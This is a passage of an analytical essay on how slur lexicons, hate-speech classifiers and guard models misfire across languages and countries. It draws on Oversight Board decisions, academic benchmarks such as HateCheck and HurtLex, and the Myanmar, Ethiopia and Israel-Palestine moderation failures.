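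There was good evidence that a local norm treated the word as a slur. In 2019 South African civil-society groups had told the company that people use it to demean a Black person "as inferior and worthy of contempt". PeaceTech Lab and Media Monitoring Africa had included it in a lexicon of hateful terms published the same year. The Oversight Board also drew on expert research and six public comments, three of them from South Africa. Everyone who posted, reported, shared or reacted to the post had an account in the country, so the audience was where the norm applied. The Board upheld the removal, so the flag counts as correct.

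A few members of the Oversight Board disagreed with the removal. They accepted that the word is a slur, but thought the exception for self-reference should apply because the user was criticising privileged members of the group that the slur targets. The majority replied that the user wrote "you" throughout and never claimed to belong to that group. The word had been listed on South African evidence, but only two of the 62 outside experts and organisations that Meta had recently consulted about the exception were from Africa.

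Separate lists can prevent a religious term from being flagged as a racial insult. In an earlier Indian case, a user wrote "kafir", which has the same Arabic origin and means a non-believer. Meta did not treat the word as a slur, but it removed the post as a veiled threat, and the Board ordered the company to restore it. A single worldwide list that also matched variant spellings would have flagged the word as a slur.

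### Türkiye: a political insult on the list

In February 2023, two days after the earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye, a former member of parliament for the ruling party confronted Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in one of the damaged cities. She called him "İngiliz uşağı", a servant of the British. Three Turkish news outlets posted videos of the confrontation. Meta removed all three videos, which together had more than 1.1 million views, because the phrase was on its Turkish slur list.

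Meta could not tell the Oversight Board when or why it had listed the phrase, though it had done so by 2021. The name of a nationality may have suggested an attack on national origin, but the phrase accuses the mayor of serving a foreign power, not of being British. Experts told the Board that critics of Ottoman leaders had used it against those who served Britain's interests. According to the experts and public comments, Turkish speakers understand it to mean someone who acts for Britain or the West in general. The accusation can be damaging, but it does not attack anyone for a protected characteristic, so the three removals were false positives.

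Additional reviewers did not correct the error. In eight reviews of the three posts, moderators found a violation six times. Second-tier reviewers, including in one case a member of Meta's regional team, agreed with them, as did the reviewers who handled the appeals. The mistake was in the list, which they were applying as Meta had instructed.

The exceptions were little help to the outlets either. Meta allowed news reports to repeat a slur only if they added context that condemned it or raised awareness of it, and the outlets had used neutral captions, as reporters usually do. Meta can also leave up a post that breaks its rules because it is newsworthy, but it did so only 68 times between June 2021 and May 2022.

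Meta restored the posts in late March 2023. On 12 April it removed the phrase from the list, along with other phrases that combine the word for servant with a nationality. The removal came from Meta's annual audit, which had begun in January, independently of the Board's inquiry. So the audit worked, but only after the phrase had been on the list for at least about two years.

The phrase fell outside the rule against ethnic slurs, and the false flags led to the removal of political news before an election. These errors are not evidence of overlap, because nothing in the case suggests that people in Türkiye do not want such a rule.

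### Kenya: a word whose meaning moved

In February 2025 a Facebook user mocked a post about Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, and called his supporters "tugeges". According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, Meta's software removed the comment and the company recorded a strike against the account. A moderator then rejected the user's appeal. Meta had added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, after people had used it widely during the 2022 election. Meta translated the word as "retarded Kikuyu". The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group, to which Gachagua belongs, and the word derives from a Kikuyu term for staring in puzzlement.

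Experts told the Oversight Board that in 2022 people had used "tugeges" mainly for Kikuyu who supposedly voted without thinking. Since then it had also come to mean blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity, and other Kenyan languages have equivalents. Two Kenyan organisations submitted comments supporting the political reading. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state agency that works against ethnic hatred, said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban the word. In June 2024 it warned that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", but it did not add the word to its lexicon of hate speech.

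The Board concluded that the word might have qualified as a slur in 2022, but not by the time of the comment and arguably not even when Meta listed it. The removal was therefore another false flag. A proxy can evidently be limited to a certain period as well as a certain place, and an annual audit may be too slow for words whose meaning changes with each election. Meta also told the Board that how often it audits depends on its resources. Rachel Olpengs, who coordinates a Kenyan coalition on content moderation, told the Board that other words will change their meaning in the coming campaign.

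The Board asked Meta about the word in June 2025, and Meta took it off the list. The full decision dates the removal to July, while the Oversight Board's *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech* dates it to June. Meta restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. The Board ruled on 9 December 2025, according to Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025).

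Many people in Kenya badly want a rule against ethnic hate speech. In 2008, violence after an earlier election killed 1,200 people and displaced hundreds of thousands, and hate speech was one of its causes. This false flag therefore occurred where the norm was strong, so the proxy's failure did not overlap with the norm's absence. Exempting Kenya from the whole rule would have been a serious mistake, while taking one word off the list did little harm.

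Meta's current methods for finding violations may produce more of these errors. In January 2025 the company announced that it would rely less on automatic detection of hateful conduct and more on user reports. But it told the Oversight Board that automatic detection and removal would continue in countries in crisis. It also kept a system for removing listed slurs in Kenya until after the 2027 election because of political tension there. If software enforces the list most strictly in tense countries, a wrongly listed word will do most of its damage in places with strong reasons to want the rule. The Board accepted the reasons for early action in Kenya but warned that automatic removal can be too broad, especially around elections.

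A platform can also reduce the harm from each false flag. The Board recommended warning users that a post may break the rules, so that they can change it. Meta replied that it already lets users on Facebook and Instagram erase a first strike by completing a short course, and that more than 80% of those who start the course finish it. This reduces the penalty, but users wrongly flagged by the list still have to study a rule they did not break.

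### Bare breasts and Indigenous dress

A proxy can also be something visible in an image. Meta bans images that show female nipples, with exceptions for breastfeeding, protest, medical images and a few other contexts. According to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), the company restricts nudity mainly because some users are sensitive to it, due to their culture or age, and because some people share sexual images of others without their consent. The ban uses the visible nipple as a proxy for both problems.

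The Board reviewed four posts of bare-chested Indigenous women in non-sexual settings:

| What the post showed | Who posted it | Meta's final decision | The Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Himba women in Namibia | An Instagram user, apparently a visitor | Remove | Restore |
| Himba people dancing | An Instagram user | Remove | Restore |
| Yanomami women in Brazil | A Brazilian political party | Keep, as newsworthy | Keep |
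| A Karo woman from Ethiopia, with a story about Mayan parenting | A German newspaper | Keep, in the spirit of the policy | Remove |

All four posts broke the rule as written, so a program that detects nipples was correct to flag them. The flags are false positives only if the target is sexual content, which is what the rule is supposed to catch. Experts told the Oversight Board that neither the Himba nor the Yanomami regard such nudity as inherently sexual. Among the Himba, it is part of their cultural identity. On this reading, the case looks like overlap, because the proxy fails on images of communities that have no norm against bare breasts.

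But the people in a picture and the people who see it may live in different places. The captions on the Himba posts were in English, or in English, French and Arabic, and the user who appeared to be a visitor probably had an audience that was not Himba. Some of these viewers may hold the norm that the women do not. Part of the Oversight Board denied that viewers' sensitivity could justify removal in this case, while the Board as a whole put more weight on the women's privacy. None of the four posts came from the women in the pictures, although the Board noted that some Indigenous women do use such images to tell their own stories.

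Consent is a bigger difficulty. A Himba woman may not mind going bare-chested and still object to a stranger publishing her photograph, so the absence of a norm against bare chests does not show the absence of a norm against publishing photographs without consent. Meta had kept the Himba posts down partly because it saw no sign that the women agreed to the sharing. The Oversight Board inferred consent from Himba custom and from the images, since the two women were looking straight at the camera and the dance seemed to be a public performance. The Board admitted that agreeing to a photograph does not always mean agreeing to its distribution.

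The picture of the Karo woman divided the Oversight Board. Her community accepts bare breasts, but the article was about the Maya, who have no comparable tradition. The majority thought the newspaper had misrepresented her culture and harmed her privacy and dignity. A minority thought it had made a minor mistake, using an agency photograph in good faith. If the majority is right, the nudity rule flagged a post that deserved removal even though her own community accepts the nudity. A visible nipple is nearly useless as a proxy for lack of consent in these cases, since it looks the same whether or not the woman agreed.

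Meta has an internal exception for nudity that a community accepts, but only specialist teams can apply it, and only to posts that have been passed up to them. The two posts that Meta left up came from accounts in a programme that gives them extra review before removal, and the Brazilian party also had a personal contact at the company. Meta removed the Himba posts before they reached the specialists. The Oversight Board recommended making the exception public and giving ordinary moderators signs to look for, such as hashtags and cultural symbols, so that they could pass on more of these posts. In Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), the company agreed to explore clearer wording. It was still assessing the idea in June 2026, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026).

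So this is a plausible but not clear case of overlap, assuming the rule aims to catch sexual content and we consider only the communities in the pictures. Meta told the Oversight Board that cultural nudity repeatedly comes up for special review, but the decision contains no counts. Overlap depends on what share of the rule's errors, and what share of all the images, involves communities that accept such nudity, and four posts cannot show either.

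## Do hate-word lists and classifiers fail mainly where the words do not offend?

To find where most of a proxy's errors fall, researchers have to run a word list or classifier over thousands of texts and compare the results with human judgements, because a handful of disputed posts is too small a sample. Meta's slur lists are confidential, so researchers have mostly used public lists and openly available classifiers.

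False flags occur almost by definition where the words do not offend, because a post wrongly flagged as hate speech conveys no hatred. People there may still want a rule against hate speech. For example, "mozzarella" was once on a published list of Greek hate words. The word offends nobody in Greece, but Greeks may still want the rule. Misses can occur anywhere, because every miss involves real hatred. Whether either type of error is more common in places that do not want the rule is a separate question.

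### Hatebase and the posts it matched

Researchers call a list of hateful words and phrases a lexicon. Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* that it is easy to build a program that searches posts for the listed terms, and anyone can see which one caused a flag. But the program ignores context and misses hatred expressed without a listed term, and somebody has to keep the list up to date in every language.

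Srba and colleagues call Hatebase the most popular of these lexicons. The public supplied Hatebase's entries, and Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013) describes its purpose as preventing genocide. The Sentinel Project launched it in 2013 and gathered more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages within five years, according to the organisation's *hate in every language we need your help* (2018). Hatebase's *How It Works* describes a vocabulary divided by region and software that estimates how likely a context is to be hateful. Users could follow trends and assess the risk of conflict, and wrongly counting a post as hateful in a trend does not remove it. Hatebase closed in 2022, and its website is now an archive.

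Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tested the list of terms alone in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, collected 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users they found, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term. At least three paid coders labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. A majority of coders labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the coders were unanimous on 1.3%. They judged 76% offensive and about 17% neither. Some of the harmless tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase listed words such as "bird" and "charlie".

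By the earlier formula, removing every tweet that matched would be worthwhile only if leaving up one piece of hate speech were more than 19 times as bad as removing one harmless tweet, even where people fully want the rule. But the 5% applies to a rule against hate speech. For a rule against offensive language in general, about four in five matches would be correct. The coders' own norms also affected the count. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive, so someone who regards sexist abuse as hate speech would find fewer false flags in the same tweets.

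Like Meta's samples of 50 posts, this sample of tweets cannot show how much hate speech the list missed. Davidson and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labelled tweets. Of the tweets it flagged as hate speech, 44% were hate speech, compared with 5% for the list, but it missed 39% of the hate speech in the sample. It wrongly flagged some rap lyrics and some tweets by people who used slurs in everyday conversation. For anyone who must use a list, Davidson and colleagues recommend a short one that produces few false flags, though a shorter list will also miss more hate speech.

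### HurtLex, a list translated from Italian

Volunteers may never cover some languages, and an alternative is to translate a good list. Bassignana, Basile and Patti began *Hurtlex* with more than 1,000 hurtful Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. They looked up each word's senses in BabelNet, a dictionary that links words in many languages by meaning, and marked by hand which senses were offensive. "Finocchio", for example, is the name of a Rome metro station, the word for fennel and an insult for a gay man. They discarded senses like the metro station and used BabelNet to find words for the remaining senses in 53 languages.

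The conservative version of HurtLex contains only translations of offensive senses. The inclusive version adds senses that are negative, like "criminal", or that people use metaphorically as insults. Two experts who sorted the senses agreed on only 61% of them. More recently, *HALTT* (2026) gave a language model the similar task of deciding whether a word has both an offensive meaning and a harmless one.

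Translation preserves what a word refers to, but it may not preserve a slur's offence. On the accounts discussed earlier, that offence comes from a ban, a history or a racist institution, which may have no counterpart in the other language. Two attempts to clean up a word list show the harm in using one unchecked.

In *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022) kept 737 of 3,114 Greek entries and considered 289 of those offensive only in some contexts. Many of the discarded entries were foreign words, repeated forms of the same word or nonsense such as "pudding head", which would rarely match a real post. Others, like "mozzarella", would often have matched harmless posts. Stamou and colleagues kept only words that all four annotators found offensive, and nobody in their group belonged to a marginalised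 community. If Lepore and Stone are right that the target group's judgement counts for more, the cleaned list may lack some words that a minority would have added.

The Bulgarian list had similar problems. Osenova (2024), in *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, reports that only 1,370 of 2,865 entries survived the first round of deletions. The entries she rejected included the words for "normal", "business owner" and "changing clothes", so a platform that used the raw list would flag ordinary Bulgarian posts. The list's stereotype labels come from the original resource, and nobody has studied whether Bulgarians hold the same stereotypes.

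### Ordinary words that are slurs in one country

A translated list will also lack insults that exist in only one country. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) employed 13 annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to collect some of these for *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*. The annotators supplied slurs, names of target groups and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts, and checked the entries of colleagues from the same country. The resulting lexicon, HATELEXICON, has 261 terms. In India, "peaceful" is a slur for Muslims. In Kenya, people use "foreskin" against uncircumcised members of the Luo, an ethnic group. Some Germans insult refugees by calling them "Goldstücke" (pieces of gold).

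A general English list would include neither "peaceful" nor "foreskin", so it would miss attacks in India and Kenya, where many people may want the rule. If a company added the words to a worldwide list, the list would flag harmless posts everywhere else. Even a list for India alone would work badly. If "peaceful" were a slur in 2% of the Indian posts that contain it, the list would flag 49 harmless posts for every attack it caught. A person or program would still have to read the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

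Maronikolakis and colleagues therefore used their lexicon mainly to choose examples for training classifiers. They trained some classifiers on 96 random posts and others on 96 posts chosen to include as many slurs and group names as possible. Using the lexicon raised the F1 score from 0.46 to 0.52 in Hindi and from 0.53 to 0.55 in German. F1 combines the accuracy of the flags with the share of hate speech caught, and a perfect score is 1, so these classifiers were still poor.

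They also looked at what an existing classifier had learned when trained to grade hateful posts from the four countries by severity. Of the ten words that most influenced its decisions in India, five were names of target groups, such as "Muslim", and only two were slurs. A classifier that learns to treat a minority's name as a sign of hatred will flag the minority's own posts about itself.

### Slurs among members of the target group

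A word that is an insult from an outsider may be friendly among members of the group it names. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) included this case in a test called *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short English sentences that were either clearly hateful or clearly not. Of these, 81 contained reclaimed slurs, which members of the target group use without hostility for themselves or each other. Around the end of 2020, they tested two classifiers trained on tweets and two commercial services.

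| System | Hateful slurs caught | Reclaimed slurs passed | Harmless swearing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets with Hatebase terms | 60.4% | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| Classifier trained on other tweets | 41.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Google Jigsaw's Perspective | 66.0% | 28.4% | 98.0% |
| Two Hat's SiftNinja | 50.0% | 18.5% | 100.0% |

All four systems could recognize harmless swearing, but they flagged most of the reclaimed slurs. Even SiftNinja, which flagged very little and caught only 9% of the hateful sentences in the test, flagged four out of five reclaimed slurs.

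The training data made a large difference for individual words. The classifier trained on tweets with Hatebase terms flagged only 2 of 19 reclaimed uses of a variant of the N-word, while the other three systems flagged all 19. The coders who labelled its training tweets had often read this variant as everyday language. But it flagged every reclaimed use of two slurs for gay men. The counts are small, but they are some evidence that a classifier can learn a group's usage if the people who label its examples recognise that usage.

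Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review related evidence about dialect. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. In a later study by Sap's team, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call this dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would flag harmless posts by Black people and miss abuse aimed at them.

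Whether reclaimed slurs are a case of overlap depends on what the rule bans. If it bans the word itself, the false flags occur in groups that often do not hold that norm among themselves, but if it bans attacks on the group, the people wrongly flagged have good reason to want the rule. Researchers can ask these people directly what they want. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators from the communities concerned said whether each use was derogatory and, separately, whether they would want a moderation model to report it. Their attitudes varied, and automated moderation did not capture the variation.

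Readers also need to know who is speaking, which the text often does not reveal. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tells language models in one of its prompts to assume that the writer belongs to the community that reclaimed the word. A platform could not safely assume this about every user.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The best evidence on how errors vary between languages comes from Sabadin and colleagues, who published their study in October 2026. They used the English HateCheck sentences and those that Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, had prepared in ten more languages. Native-speaking experts wrote the sentences and adapted them to each language instead of translating them literally. Sabadin and colleagues picked two kinds:

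- **Harmless look-alikes**, 882 to 973 per language, resemble hate speech without being hateful. Some deny a hateful claim ("No Muslim deserves to die"), quote hate speech in order to condemn it, mention a minority or contain a swear word. The English set also has reclaimed slurs.
- **Implicit hate**, 138 to 145 sentences per language, attacks a group without slurs, swearing or open insults, for instance by suggesting that its members belong in a zoo.

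They ran five systems on these sentences. One was a lexicon, the conservative version of HurtLex without very common words such as "people". Another was a toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages, which flagged any sentence that scored at least 0.5. The other three were guard models, which check an AI system's inputs or outputs against a safety policy: two versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion). In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of look-alikes flagged and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed.

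| Language | Lexicon | Classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
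| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding founded and run Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues that software should recognise what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq works on. They did not test any such software, so the study gives evidence only of weaknesses in the alternatives. They have published their code and the result for every sentence.

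The test sentences have limits too. The roughly 140 examples of implicit hate in each language come from only about 20 templates, filled in with the names of different groups, so one odd template affects several results. The sentences differ between languages, and some of the Arabic ones may be harder. The learned systems may have seen HateCheck in training, since it has been public for years. The guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts on a social network. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good HateCheck score shows only that a system lacks a particular weakness.

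### Why the lexicon's errors trade off

The lexicon flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences and missed 60.7% of the implicit hate. In Arabic it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences but missed all of the implicit hate. The other languages mostly fall in between, and those with a higher rate of one error tend to have a lower rate of the other.

Sabadin and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation. They rank the languages by false flags and again by misses, and compare each language's two ranks. If D is the difference between the ranks and n is the number of languages,

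$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum D^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. English, for example, ranks first for false flags and tenth for misses, so its D is 9. The squared differences add up to 418.5, which gives −0.90, or −0.91 after correcting for the tie between Arabic and Hindi.

This pattern arises when matches have nothing to do with hatred. If listed words appear in a share c of both hateful and harmless sentences, the lexicon will flag a share c of the harmless ones and miss a share 1 − c of the hateful ones. The two error rates then add up to 100%, as they would if sentences were flagged at random. The lexicon's actual rates add up to between 95% and 114% in every language. In English the total is 113%, which is worse than chance, because the lexicon flagged a larger share of harmless sentences than of hateful ones.

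The value of c varies between languages and depends on how many of the words that people use are on the list. Most of the implicit hate that the lexicon caught contained names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", and the same names caused false flags. Adding words did not help. When Sabadin and colleagues put the very common English words back, misses fell to 45.7%, but false flags rose to 70.2%.

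The test puts word lists at a disadvantage because it leaves out hateful sentences with slurs, which the lists are made to catch. The 100% figure for Arabic means that the list caught no implicit hate, though it may well have caught some open insults. For the same reason, the results cannot show whether HurtLex works best in Italian, its original language.

### Classifiers and guard models

The classifier's two error rates also trade off, with a correlation of −0.73, but for a different reason. Its typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same cut-off of 0.5 for every language, it flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese (58%, against 42% in French) and missed more hateful ones in French (54%, against 25% in Portuguese). A separate cut-off for each language could even out these differences, but it would reduce one error only by increasing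 the other, because the classifier could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones in any language.

Lists and classifiers can fail in opposite ways in the same language. In an earlier study, Röttger and colleagues tested a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it, the classifier left only 10% unflagged in Arabic, compared with 38% in Italian, but it caught 75% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with 62% in Italian. HurtLex, which has thin coverage of Arabic, flagged almost nothing in that language.

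The guard models distinguish hateful from harmless sentences better in most languages, and their errors follow different patterns. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of the look-alikes in every language except Hindi, and it missed 15% of the hate in English, 50% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi. The larger version made fewer errors of both kinds in nine languages. In Arabic and Hindi it flagged fewer look-alikes but missed more hate. PolyGuard flagged more than half of the look-alikes in every language and missed very little hate outside Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic it flagged 69% of the look-alikes, its highest rate, and missed 16% of the hate, more than in any language except Hindi.

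Native speakers could label the same Arabic sentences far more accurately than PolyGuard. Their two error rates added up to about 28%, compared with 85% for PolyGuard. By a related measure, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did clearly worse than native speakers.

False flags alone give a misleading picture of the Hindi results. Röttger and colleagues wrote the Hindi sentences in Latin letters, as many people do online, while HurtLex lists Hindi words in the Devanagari script. The lexicon could not match a single word, so it made no false flags. All three guard models made fewer false flags and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Each model's false-flag and miss rates add up to between 95% and 97%, little better than the 100% expected from guessing. The classifier missed only 19% of the implicit hate, so software can handle romanised Hindi.

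### Coverage and demand

The lexicon's errors vary with its coverage of a language, and the differences between languages are larger than chance would produce. Sabadin and colleagues did not ask whether speakers of any language want a rule against hate speech, and the test sentences do not show this. Röttger and colleagues used one definition of hate speech for all the languages and told annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. This keeps the category independent of local norms, as a test of overlap requires, but it also means the labels do not show what people in each place object to.

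Native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless French look-alikes as hateful. They may hold a stricter norm than the definition, or they may have applied the definition carelessly. Röttger and colleagues' experts blamed carelessness for most of the disagreement across the ten languages, but people would have to be asked separately about their own views to establish which explanation is right.

The Arabic test sentences are in Egyptian Arabic, the Spanish ones in Argentinian Spanish and the Portuguese ones in Brazilian Portuguese, so they may not represent other countries that speak those languages. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, warn that collecting hate-speech data by language can hide such differences between countries. Test sentences also cannot show how common look-alikes and attacks are in real posts. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024)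 instead drew a random sample of all tweets from a single day, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and found that the amount of hate speech varied widely.

Suppose an English-speaking place and an Arabic-speaking place each produce 1,000 harmless look-alikes and 1,000 implicit attacks. At the measured rates, the lexicon wrongly flags 527 look-alikes and misses 607 attacks in the English-speaking place, and wrongly flags 43 look-alikes and misses all 1,000 attacks in the Arabic-speaking one. If only the English-speaking place does not want the rule, 92% of the false flags fall where the rule is unwanted, but most of the misses do not. If only the Arabic-speaking place does not want it, 62% of the misses fall where the rule is unwanted, but most of the false flags do not. The error rates are the same in both cases.

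If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the loss in the Arabic-speaking place is 43 when nobody there wants the rule and 1,043 when everybody does. A company that counted only false flags would count 43 in both cases and might think the list suited the place well, even though it caught none of the 1,000 attacks.

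## When does moderation fail in the places that need the rule?

Laboratory tests leave out demand for the rule. It was easier to see in Myanmar, because local groups had been raising concerns with Facebook (now Meta) since 2012. Facebook made both kinds of error there. In May 2017 it removed posts about chairs and chickpeas, while incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the country's west, stayed up.

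### Myanmar: one banned word and a great deal of incitement

"Kalar" traditionally means a person of Indian origin, or anything Indian. According to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship*, ultra-nationalists had begun using it to attack Muslims, especially the Rohingya. Facebook began removing posts containing the word, but the same characters occur in the Burmese for chair ("kalar htaing"), split pea or chickpea ("kalar pae"), camel ("kalar oat") and curtain ("kalarkaar"). Facebook also removed a man's post asking where he could get his back pain cured, because the Burmese for "cure" followed by a question word looks much like the slur.

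Facebook also removed posts by people who objected to the slur or to those who used it. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that the word was now banned, the company deleted his post and barred him from posting, liking and sharing for 24 hours. It removed another user's post criticising extreme nationalism. A filter that checked the neighbouring characters, as one user suggested, would have allowed the posts about chairs and chickpeas, but it would still have caught Aung Kaung Myat's post because he had used the word itself.

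Nobody has published a count of these false flags. The AFP report *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, published by Frontier Myanmar, mentions dozens of barred users, while the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, describes a mass takedown. Two users called a protest under the name "We own Kalar", and some 1,400 people said they were interested in attending. The organisers argued that people had used the word for centuries and complained that Facebook took no action against fake accounts that spread hate.

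The organisers rejected a ban on the word but apparently wanted a rule against hate speech. Many of the false flags fell on people who did not hold the norm "do not say kalar", which looks like overlap if that is the norm in question. But if the norm is "do not stir up hatred of Muslims", some of the same people were asking Facebook to enforce it.

Three months later, in August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission later called for criminal investigations of the army's conduct and described how people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the company's role. For the resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted around 60 people, including activists and representatives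 of civil-society groups, companies and the government.

Most of the people who spoke to BSR said that too much harmful content stayed up. One called Facebook's rules "mostly fine" but poorly enforced. Most worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much, and one said that lives were at risk in the situations they dealt with. This is good evidence that many of the people the rule was meant to protect wanted it, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because BSR deliberately concentrated on activists, marginalised groups and others at severe risk. BSR also found deep-rooted discriminatory beliefs among teachers, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities.

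According to the Toda Peace Institute, Myanmar groups warned Facebook in at least five in-person briefings at its California headquarters from 2014 onwards and urged it to hire local experts, but it hired no Myanmar staff until early 2019. BSR, however, reports that Facebook had more than 60 Burmese and Myanmar-focused staff by autumn 2018, none of them based in the country. The two organizations may be counting different people.

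Facebook's own figures don't show how much hate speech it missed in Myanmar. Its software or staff found 13% of the hate speech it removed there in the last quarter of 2017 before anyone reported it, and 52% in the second quarter of 2018. These percentages leave out the hate speech that Facebook never removed. Suppose users post 10,000 attacks and the company removes 1,000 of them, having found 520 by itself. Its detection rate is then 52%, although it has missed 90% of the attacks. Facebook (2018) reported action on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year, but nobody can calculate the share it missed without knowing how many attacks there were.

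A better word list would not have caught some of the worst material. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and removed 52 pages. Some of these pages looked like independent news or opinion but covertly pushed the army's messages, and finding them required working out who ran them. Users in Myanmar also tended to copy and paste posts instead of using the share button, so removing the original could leave many copies in place.

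In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) argues that BSR sidestepped the difficult questions the UN mission raised about social media and mass atrocities.

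### Northern Ethiopia: reports that came to nothing

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's government and its allies fought forces from the northern region of Tigray. In a 2023 report, *A Death Sentence for My Father*, Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's recommendation algorithms had amplified hatred of Tigrayans and that Meta had failed to moderate it adequately.

The title refers to Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry. In October 2021, Facebook posts named him, showed his photograph and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. His son Abrham reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November gunmen killed Meareg outside his home. Facebook told Abrham only after the killing that it had removed one of the posts.

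A member of the target group had reported the abuse, but the company failed to act on the report in time. The posts were also dangerous mainly because they identified a man and made an accusation against him in wartime, which no list of slurs would detect.

### Arabic and Hebrew: opposite errors in one conflict

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta commissioned another review from BSR, which reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and had left up too much Hebrew content that broke its rules.

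Much of the difference came from Meta's tools. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged far more Arabic posts. Meta's rules also reflected American law on terrorist organisations, which affected Palestinians more because several Palestinian groups are listed under it. Some Arabic posts went to reviewers who did not know the Palestinian dialect.

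One error closely resembled the "kalar" case. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and added the hashtag "AlAqsa" to a block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, where some of the events people were discussing had taken place.

The review found that moderation missed violating posts in Hebrew, which had no classifier, and wrongly flagged posts in Arabic, which had one. A neglected language therefore doesn't simply have more errors. Demand for a rule is also hard to measure by language. Many of the people attacked in Hebrew posts were Arabic speakers, so a survey of Hebrew speakers alone would leave out much of the target group. BSR did not measure how much either population wanted the rule, but a lack of demand among Palestinians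 would be an odd explanation for the missing classifier.

### Half a million tweets from one day

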